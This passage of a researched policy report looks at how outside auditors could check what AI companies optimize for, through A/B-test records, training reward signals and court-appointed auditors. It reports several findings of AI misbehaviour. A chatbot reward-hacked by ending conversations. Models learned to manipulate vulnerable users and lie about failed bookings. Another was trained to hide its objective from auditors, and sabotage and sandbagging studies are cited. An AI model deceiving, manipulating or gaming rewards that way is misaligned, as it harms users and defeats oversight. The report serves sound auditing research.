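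A launch rate of 78% is high. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) considers launch rates from 5% to 35%, a range that covers published estimates of how often tests succeed at several large companies. But this company may release most of what it tests, so the auditor should also count the opposite conflicts, where a test raised task success but lowered return rate. If the company shipped 6 of 35 such tests, or 17% (with an interval of about 8% to 33%), return rate would look very much like the effective target, whatever the company's official goals were. If it shipped 27 of the 35, the 78% would be weak evidence about its priorities.

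This result would contradict a claim to judge success by whether people got what they came for, but not OpenAI's promise about time spent. To test that promise, the auditor would repeat the count using minutes of use instead of return rate.

The files might also contain innocent explanations. Some of the 31 versions may have been much cheaper to run or may have fixed a security problem. The auditor should look for such explanations in comments written before the launch, since people can easily think of reasons later.

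### Estimating the weight of each metric

Counting conflicts treats a large gain in return with a tiny loss in task success the same as a tiny gain with a large loss. A logistic regression uses the size of each change, and it can include all 400 tests. It estimates how the probability p that the company releases a version depends on several metrics at once:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃M + b₄C

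Here R, T, M and C are the measured percentage changes in return rate, task success, minutes of use and running cost. Each b is the weight the company gave the corresponding metric in its decisions, with the others held constant. If b₁ is 1.6 and b₂ is 0.4, a 1% rise in return rate multiplies the odds of a launch by about 5 (e^1.6), while a 1% rise in task success multiplies them by about 1.5 (e^0.4). In effect, the company values a 1% gain in return rate as much as a 4% gain in task success.

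The weight on minutes, b₃, bears directly on OpenAI's claim. If b₃ is clearly above zero, versions that people used for longer were more likely to be released than versions that did equally well on return, task success and cost. If it is close to zero with a narrow margin of error, the company has good evidence for its denial, much better than a blog post.

Return rate and minutes tend to rise together, so separating their weights may take far more than 400 tests. If staff actually decide by the number of messages sent, and the auditor leaves that out, the analysis may wrongly attribute those decisions to minutes. In the paper behind Spotify's rule, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) observe that the reasoning behind launches is "seldom transparent" and often varies a lot from team to team. A single company-wide weight could therefore hide one team that pursues minutes and another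 that ignores them.

Netflix has analyzed its past A/B tests in a similar way, though for a different purpose. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses 123 of them to estimate what would have happened if the company had decided them all by a different rule. One new rule would have increased the total gain in Netflix's main business metric by an estimated 33%, and the company adopted it. An auditor could instead look for the rule that best reproduces a company's actual decisions. If "release whatever raises minutes of use" matched 90% of past launches and "release whatever raises task success" matched 60%, a company that claimed to optimize for task success would need to explain the difference.

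Chou and colleagues also warn of the winner's curse. A version often wins its test partly through luck, so its measured gain tends to be larger than its real one. An auditor who added up the recorded gains from a year of launches could overstate how much those launches raised usage. The researchers propose splitting each test's users at random, picking the winner using one part and measuring its effect on the other.

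### Why outsiders need the company's records

Outside researchers could try to avoid all this by measuring the effect of each update themselves, but they would need a huge number of people. By the usual rule of thumb, a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

users in each group, where p is the starting rate and d is the size of the difference. Suppose half of a chatbot's users return on a given day, and an update raises that to 50.5%. Then p is 0.5, d is 0.005 and n is 160,000. With 500 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 9 percentage points.

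For a chatbot with a billion users, an increase of half a percentage point means 5 million more people a day. The company can easily detect it, because the test needs two groups of 160,000, together about 0.03% of those users. If outside researchers paid each participant $20, they would spend $6.4 million to study one update. They also could not choose who gets which version, so they could not rule out that a news event or the start of the school term had brought people back.

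Published code isn't enough for an audit either. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network from outside with only part of its code, and lists questions that the researchers couldn't answer without undisclosed settings or interviews with engineers. It contrasts this with an earlier framework for companies' internal audits, which assumes access to design documents and staff. Auditing launch decisions requires giving the same access to someone who doesn't work for the company.

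### How the records can mislead

A company could pass a careless audit by renaming a metric. If "time spent" became "session depth", a search of the register for the old name would find nothing. An auditor should ask for the code that calculates each metric, then check which metrics rise and fall with minutes of use. The list of metrics in a file may also have changed since the decision. GrowthBook, another testing platform, lets staff add goals and guardrails to an experiment retroactively. Auditors therefore need the dated history of each file. They can also add metrics retroactively to calculate minutes of use for old tests where nobody reported them.

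A company's target is even harder to identify when it uses a composite score. Many companies cannot wait six months to see whether an update improves retention, so they decide by a proxy such as engagement, which responds within days. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), which applies its method to tests at Netflix, recommends a weighted average of the proxy and the long-term goal. The best weight on the long-term goal is higher in large tests, where the company can measure it more precisely, and lower if the proxy tracks it well. This method is statistically sound, but the weights can differ from test to test. An executive could truthfully say that the company's goal is long-term retention even if short-term engagement decides most of its smaller tests, so the auditor needs the weights used in each test.

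Some tests never appear in the register. Engineers can use a feature gate, a switch that turns a feature on for a chosen share of users, to release a change to 5% of people, watch the usage charts and then extend it to everyone. They may not think of this as an experiment. According to Statsig's documentation, its software automatically logs which users pass through a gate, so auditors should be able to find these cases in the traffic logs.

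A file may also omit the reasons for a decision and record only that a manager shipped version B, because the argument took place in a meeting or chat channel. The auditor should ask for messages from the days before each sampled launch, especially in conflict cases. If the company can't produce the reasons for some of these decisions, the auditor should report their share alongside the results.

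Sometimes nobody argued about which version to launch, because software made the choice. Statsig's Autotune tool, for example, automatically steers users towards whichever version does best on a single metric. If that metric is messages per user, the tool selects for longer conversations, and auditors have nobody to interview about the decision. Auditors should therefore list every automated test and its metric. A milder form of selection happens before testing, when teams propose only features they expect to make users return more often. The register would then contain few conflicts, and the rejected proposals would be more informative than the tests.

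Auditors also can't find a conflict with something that nobody measured. For example, OpenAI didn't track sycophancy in its tests before the April 2025 update of ChatGPT.

### A group that gets no updates

A universal holdout, a random group of users who receive no product updates for six or twelve months, would address several of these problems at once. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the updates, including unlogged tests and changes that no human chose. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a holdout as part of a settlement or court order against social media companies. The plan would also give outside experts a running inventory of product experiments with their results, access to teams' goals, and new measures of harm in the company's tests. It also calls for separate figures for the heaviest users, such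 as the top 1% or 0.1%.

A holdout would show whether a year of updates raised weekly minutes, but not whether anyone intended that, so it can complement the conflict cases but not replace them. It would also be awkward for a chatbot, because models improve so fast that people kept on last year's model would be much worse off, and the company would have to keep running the old model. Lubin and colleagues would exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold, which for a chatbot would include most safety fixes. But if a company could label any update a safety fix, the holdout would soon stop being a useful comparison.

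### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

An audit of launch decisions requires very little personal data. The auditor mostly reads aggregate figures, such as the change in minutes per user, and does not need to read anyone's conversations. Recalculating a result does require individual usage records, but Lubin and colleagues point out that these can stay on the company's systems and that the auditor's reports can contain only aggregates.

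Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a register of experiments lists nearly everything the company has learned about its product, including ideas that failed, and would be valuable to competitors. To protect this information, the auditor could work on the company's premises and publish only counts, weights and margins of error. OpenAI already has a comparable arrangement for another purpose. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and rules on publication. The pilot's stated remit does not cover how OpenAI chooses between versions of ChatGPT, but the same protocols would suit that work.

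The cost of an audit depends on the state of the records. If it takes two hours to read a file, a sample of 400 takes one person about 20 weeks, which is a trivial expense for a company that paid $1.1 billion for its testing platform. The time engineers spend explaining old metrics and retrieving old logs is likely to cost more. Even a good archive can be hard to search. Lopez Kaufman and colleagues admit that Booking.com struggled to answer questions about everything it had learned on one subject. Labelling tests didn't solve the problem, and keeping the labels consistent and up to date was not sustainable. A random sample partly avoids this problem, since the auditor doesn't have to know what to search for.

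### Meta's 2020 election study

Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US presidential election is a useful precedent because the outside researchers still depended on the company despite good safeguards. When it announced the project that August, Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance, ask participants for informed consent and publish in open-access journals. It also planned to release de-identified data so that others could check the results, and invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe and comment publicly. Two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. Meta did not pay the outside researchers, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

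Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. He called it "independence by permission", as he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, he said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the academics had the final say over their conclusions, but Meta helped shape the questions and methods, and Wagner found that it "set the agenda" in ways that reduced their independence.

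The order of publication also mattered. Wagner said Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show only small effects, and pushed to finish those papers first (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). When the papers came out, Nick Clegg wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academics disagreed with the company's account of their results.

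The academics were also studying the feed's effects on people, not how Facebook decided which version to release. An AI company could give researchers good data on how its chatbot affects loneliness and still reveal nothing about how it decides what to launch. Auditors of launch decisions would need control over the questions, the sample and the timing of publication. Whether they get it depends largely on who appoints and pays them. They would also depend less on the company if they themselves drew the sample of experiments from the traffic logs, because its staff couldn't then choose which ones they see.

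## Checking what a model was rewarded for in training

An audit of A/B tests shows how a company chooses between finished versions of its chatbot, but not why those versions behave as they do. Training could favour long conversations even if the company ignores conversation length when deciding which version to launch. To check for this, an inspector needs to see the reward signals used in training. Companies have published enough about training on user behaviour to suggest what the inspector should look for.

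### Companies that trained on user behaviour

The companion app Chai openly rewarded long conversations. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user sent at least one or two more messages after it. They trained a reward model to predict this label from millions of logged replies. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In live tests, the average conversation became up to 70% longer.

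The researchers also tried rewarding replies that users did not ask the chatbot to regenerate, and compared the results over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal based on regenerated replies barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as the signal based on continued chatting. It sounds like a measure of quality, and probably is one, so an inspector who looked only for signals named after retention would miss one of the most effective ways to increase retention.

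Chai used its reward model to choose between replies and left the chat model itself unchanged, but Meta has trained a chat model directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to the Meta AI assistant's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. If the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

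They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three models that each gave this reward a different weight, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They tested all three models on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
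| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, in one case answering a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta chose hearts partly for their link to retention, but training on them made the chatbot less likely to keep people talking, at least within a conversation. Knowing why a company chose a signal therefore isn't enough to predict its effect.

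Meta's stated goal for its character chatbots was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* reports week-long A/B tests of eight versions launched between mid-2024 and April 2025. Seven of them increased both how widely people used the chatbots (by up to 8.8%) and how much each active person used them (by up to 19.4%). The main reward came from annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. It didn't use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning because it considered them too easy to exploit, partly because people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Instead, it used them to help select answers for the next version to imitate. A truthful list of Meta's reinforcement learning rewards would therefore have left out its predictions of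 whether users would keep chatting.

Newer work replaces live users with simulated ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a particular person would respond to an item, including any comment they might leave. The model's training samples come from 636 million records of engagement on a platform. If a company used such a simulator to reward a chatbot, an inspector would also need to examine the simulator's training data.

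None of these papers is about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025 is different from a reward for minutes of use or return visits.

### Manipulation of a small minority

Training on user feedback can also produce behaviour that standard tests miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

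That model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed flight bookings, it now learned to talk people out of booking.

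Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers also gave the vulnerable users traits that made them easy to recognize, though the result held when they removed the explicit hints. The experiment still gives an inspector a good reason to ask for the conversations used in training. Williams and colleagues found that an AI judge could detect the more blatant manipulation when it read the model's answers to such conversations, but only the company has the conversations its product was trained on.

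### What an inspector would ask for

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Every reward signal, with its weight, scale and dates of use | Inputs such as minutes, messages, return visits or reactions |
| Every other use of a reward model | Choosing training examples, choosing live replies or blocking launches |
| The reward model's training data | What counted as a good answer, and which habits went with it |
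| Instructions to annotators | Requests to favour "engaging" answers |
| Conversations used in training | Different treatment of small groups of users |
| Scores on matched pairs of answers | Whether flattery or a hook raises the score |

A reward model can affect a product even if it has no weight in training. Chai used its model only in the live app, where having it choose from 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart predictor to block the release of models that would receive fewer hearts. It would be an effective filter, since its average scores for ten past models had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts those models received in A/B tests.

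Training data can reveal a problem before training starts. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so an inspector might have predicted that the model would learn to say goodbye. The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

To make a matched pair, an inspector changes one feature of an answer, for example by adding "Want to hear one more trick?" to the end, and has the reward model score both versions. Many reward models are trained so that the difference in scores, d, gives the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer:

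P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the hook adds 0.4 to the score, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the version with the hook about 60% of the time. If this happened across a thousand varied pairs, training would probably produce more hooks. Some of the pairs should be ones where a follow-up question is needed, because a good reward model ought to favour the version with the question in those cases.

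A chat model can pick up a feature in training even if that feature doesn't affect the reward model's score. In an experiment described in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An inspector should therefore also compare saved copies of the chat model from before and after each stage of training.

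### How a weight changes the preferred answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to check a business plan, and the model being trained writes two answers. The plain answer says the plan will lose money and explains how to fix it. The warm answer mentions the losses briefly, praises the idea and offers to design a logo together. The scores in this example are invented, but the weights on helpfulness and safety are those from Meta's experiment.

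| Answer | Helpfulness (weight 0.7) | Safety (weight 0.3) | User approval (weight w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Warm | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The plain answer's total reward is 0.83 + 0.3w, and the warm answer's is 0.76 + 0.8w. If w is 0.1, the plain answer wins by 0.86 to 0.84. If w is 0.3, the warm answer wins by 1.00 to 0.92. The totals are equal when w is 0.14. (Meta applied each signal to its own set of prompts, so its weights did not combine in quite this way.)

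The weights mean little without the scales. If the company measured approval from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the two approval scores would be 1.5 and 4, and the warm answer would win even with w at 0.1. A company could truthfully publish a small weight for a signal that decides most comparisons.

An inspector would learn more by counting how often a signal changes which answer ranks first. They could take 10,000 prompts from training, rank the model's answers to each with the approval signal included, and rank them again without it. If the top answer changed for 40% of prompts, approval would be a major target whatever its nominal weight. If it changed for 2%, the inspector should still check which prompts those were. In Meta's test, the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer answer may matter most to lonely users.

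### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

An inspector could also study the trained model, which would be useful if the records were incomplete or if training had produced something nobody intended. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could find an objective that colleagues had hidden in a version of Claude. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment and quotes two of the researchers.

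The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, even at the expense of what people wanted. The researchers trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide its objective when asked about it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on an open model with a simpler training method. Their model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general objective.

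Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model through the API, and failed despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to keep its objective secret only when speaking as the assistant, so the "user" it wrote sometimes revealed it. This happened in only 1.2% of samples, according to the later replication, and the technique failed on the replicated model. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can sometimes interpret. Some of these parts became active when the model was exploiting a bias, even in innocent conversations.

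The result supports giving inspectors more than API access, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped. The teams with training data also had an advantage that a real inspector might lack, because some of that data described the biases outright. A company that rewarded its model for return visits would have no reason to train it on documents describing that reward.

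Finding a model's objective is also different from finding what its company rewarded. A model rewarded for hearts may have become more cheerful without gaining a goal of collecting them. An audit could correctly report that such a model had no hidden objective, even though the company had trained it to increase engagement.

### Success rates of auditing tools

Researchers now give much of this work to AI agents, which can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were both key to success.

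*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many varied passages for the target to complete. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did worse than this one. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are available in late 2026, so a better agent might find more.

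Two of the planted behaviours, constant flattery and steering people towards an emotional bond, are close to what an inspector would look for in a chatbot optimized for engagement. The agent found both reliably through ordinary chat because they showed up in everyday answers. It had much more trouble with models that praised everything Anthropic's researchers did but treated other people normally. After gaining a tool that made the target write users' messages, it identified this behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models. A chatbot that manipulated only lonely users might also be hard to catch, because it would treat other users normally.

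Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better results. *Pando* (2026), a test using 720 specially trained models, found that when models explained their decisions honestly, asking them questions worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. Most of those tools failed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

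It is uncertain how far these rates apply to real products. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help with ones that arise naturally. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, says its experiment offers no quantitative guarantees.

If the rates did apply, a search that found nothing would still be only modest reassurance. Suppose an inspector thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds 58% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 50% to about 30%. If the method finds only 22% of them, the probability falls to about 44%.

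Anthropic's staff took part in several of these experiments, and the company uses auditing agents on Claude before release. That is a point in its favour, but outsiders can't learn from it which reward signals Claude was trained on or how much weight each one had.

### Proving how a model was trained

Inspecting records is of little use if the company hands over the wrong ones. An inspector has four main ways to check that a stated training run produced a given model, and could combine them.

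The simplest method is a commitment. Before training, the company runs its data, code and reward settings through a hash function, which turns each file into a short fingerprint. The company then publishes the fingerprints or gives them to an inspector. Changing even one character in a file would change its fingerprint, so the company can't quietly substitute a different file later. Any company could do this today at almost no cost. But a commitment shows only that the files haven't changed, not that the company used them to train the model.

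An inspector can check what a model was rewarded for by re-running parts of its training. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and commits to each copy. The inspector picks intervals at random and, for each one, starts from the saved copy, repeats the training with the committed files, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If the company used a secret reward in 20 of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who re-ran 100 would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the company cheated in only one interval, the chance would be 10%.

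An inspector can feasibly re-run some stages of training, but the results rarely match exactly because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest company could try to hide changes within them. Reinforcement learning also involves random choices, which the company would have to record. Cost need not be the main obstacle. Han and colleagues used 256 chips for one or two days, which would cost between $18,000 and $37,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning for a leading chatbot in 2026 probably costs far more, but an inspector could re-run only the part that used data about users.

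Secure hardware avoids the need to repeat the work. A chip can contain a secret key that its owner can't normally read, and use the key to sign a record of which software it ran on which data. Some AI chips already on sale have similar features. However, researchers with physical access have extracted keys from several secure processors, and an AI company often controls the building where its chips are. If the company might try to cheat, someone else would have to guard the hardware or check it for tampering.

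A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a company carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. This would suit companies that want to protect their weights and training data, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe proving the full training of a large language model as "prohibitively expensive". In their more limited system, the company commits to the finished model, then proves how it scores on chosen texts by a measure the auditor has defined. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the researchers covered took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

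Such a proof certifies what a model does, but not how the company trained it. Similar methods could still help with reward inspection. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable service for reward models. If such a service could handle a company's real reward model, the company might prove the model's scores on an inspector's matched pairs without handing over the model. The paper also cites VeriLoRA, a 2026 system that applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is closer to the stage where user feedback usually enters.

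### When the proof is sound and the target is hidden

A company could prove every step of its training and still be optimizing for engagement through a proxy. Meta could in principle prove that it trained a model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0.1 on hearts. The proof would support a statement that no reward signal measured time or return visits, but it would not show that researchers had chosen hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. To learn that, an inspector would need the research proposal or a test of whether hearts predict return visits.

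The same problem affects training data. A fingerprint can show that the company used a particular set of human preferences, but not that it asked annotators to choose the more engaging answer. A proof of training also would not reveal anything about launch decisions, or about Chai's method, since Chai used its reward model to choose between replies after training.

An inspector could address part of this by repeating the relevant stage of training with the suspect signal's weight set to zero. An A/B test of the original and retrained models would then measure how much the signal changed minutes of use and return visits, whatever the company called the signal. Meta's test of three weights on hearts already used this design, so a company that trains on user feedback would mainly need to report usage as well.

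## Choosing and empowering an independent auditor

A company that picks its auditor, sets the questions and decides what to publish can control the result of an audit, even if it gives the auditor every launch review and reward signal it has. Whoever sets up an audit has to decide who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who receives the findings, how much the public learns and what happens if the report is unfavorable.

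The best evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes how, for a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging why a manager launched a new version of a chatbot.

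### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement, between Meta and 51 attorneys general. It ended the Oakland trial at which a data scientist had described Instagram's rejection of a safety feature. Meta denied the states' allegations. The judgment limits people under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocks access between midnight and 6 a.m., apart from messaging, unless a parent changes these settings. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer them a feed without personalized ranking.

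The judgment also creates an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the choice of auditor. Meta can therefore block a harsh critic, and the states can block a firm they consider too close to the company.

The auditor may see any records, systems and staff "reasonably relevant and sufficient" to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. That includes raw data, internal documents and employees' messages, but not legally privileged material. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* gives an example. Each year Meta must certify how many accounts belonging to children under 13 it has removed from each platform, and the auditor then checks how Meta recorded the removals and calculated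 the totals.

The auditor will also receive data on how teenagers respond to the prompts that interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use. A similar tool barely reduced use in TikTok's internal test, a result that became public through a badly redacted court filing. If the new prompts also have little effect, the states should learn this from the auditor. The Wisconsin Department of Justice describes the auditor's job as assessing "both the implementation and efficacy" of the new features.

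The auditor reports to the committee and can take concerns to it directly. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The states can ask the court to enforce the terms, so a bad report leads to enforcement only if they are willing to act on it. Summaries of the findings will be public, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

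The engagement starts two months after the settlement takes effect, which would be in late October 2026 based on the payment dates reported by PPC Land. It ends 120 days after the fifth annual report. Most of Meta's obligations last for ten years, so the states will have to monitor them without this auditor for roughly half that time.

The judgment also bars Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If Meta announced in 2028 that its prompts had cut teenagers' use by a third, the auditor would have the data to check the figure, and a false claim could breach the judgment. The judgment less clearly covers a statement that Meta does not "optimize directly" for time spent, because that statement concerns the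 company's goals rather than a safety feature.

The auditor's remit has the same gap. None of the main terms that Meta and the states have described limits what Instagram's ranking optimizes for or what its product teams aim for. While checking the daily limit, an auditor might come across a launch review that counts longer use as a benefit, but would have no clear duty to look for one. Meta could pass every annual audit while its ranking system favoured whatever most reliably kept teenagers on Instagram for their full two hours.

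A research foundation set up under the same agreement may answer some questions that the auditor doesn't. Meta (2026) says it will share data from consenting users with the foundation for independent studies of teenagers' well-being. Researchers could use the data to study how heavy use relates to sleep or mood, though teenagers who consent may differ from those who refuse. They would not learn from it why Meta released one version of a feature instead of another.

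### Why the reported totals differ

Press reports put the settlement at anything from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The figures fit together if they cover different combinations of three deals:

| Part | Most that Meta could pay |
|---|---|
| Claims by 51 attorneys general about young users | $16.7 billion |
| Claims about Cambridge Analytica, a data scandal that became public in 2018 | $0.46 billion |
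| Separate agreement with Texas | $1.335 billion |

The first two parts add up to the $17.1 billion that several attorneys general cited, allowing for rounding. The first and third add up to Meta's figure of about $18 billion. ComplexDiscovery cautions that the published documents don't fully explain how the totals relate, so this explanation is inferred from the arithmetic.

Meta counts 52 attorneys general because it includes Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) referred to a lawsuit by 33 states, the number that first sued in 2023. ComplexDiscovery had found no published text of the Texas agreement by August 29 and could not establish whether it provides for an auditor.

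About $5.3 billion of Meta's $18 billion depends on its rivals accepting similar limits and payments. To meet the condition on limits, a rival must also submit to an independent audit for at least five years. If TikTok and YouTube joined, the states could compare how well the same kind of time limit works on competing apps.

### The dispute over the auditor

Supporters of the settlement consider the auditor one of its main strengths. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that it would help ensure the protections "are actually effective". Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers also consider it a key element, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which had pursued Meta separately, could not get an equivalent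 in the court order it won earlier in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, nevertheless considers the multistate deal weaker than his own state's.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements but objected that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. He said parents will be unlikely to see the data, so they can't decide for themselves whether the platform is safe enough for their child. Public summaries only partly address his objection, because a summary might include a finding that Meta "met its obligations" but omit how often strangers contacted teenagers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also describes the agreement's public reporting as limited, though it calls the agreement a key milestone.

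More of the record may come out in other cases. The settlement does not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts, and ComplexDiscovery notes that their lawyers could request the certifications and test data that Meta prepares for the auditor. Meta could still object that the material is privileged, confidential or irrelevant.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone independent to measure the harm itself. "The level of harm … cannot be what Meta says it is," he said. His objection applies to AI companies too, because an auditor who verifies OpenAI's calculation of "trust" still accepts OpenAI's definition of it.

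The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the settlement over surveillance and does not question the auditor's independence. EFF (2026) argues that the settlement requires Meta to track its users more closely, partly to supply the auditor with data, and that nothing stops the attorneys general from seeking the same data for law enforcement. This risk is real when an auditor has to verify ages or study messages between teenagers and adults, but it is much smaller in an audit of launch decisions, which needs little personal data.

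### Facebook's privacy assessor

An earlier outside assessor did not stop the failure behind the settlement's Cambridge Analytica claims. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017 the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

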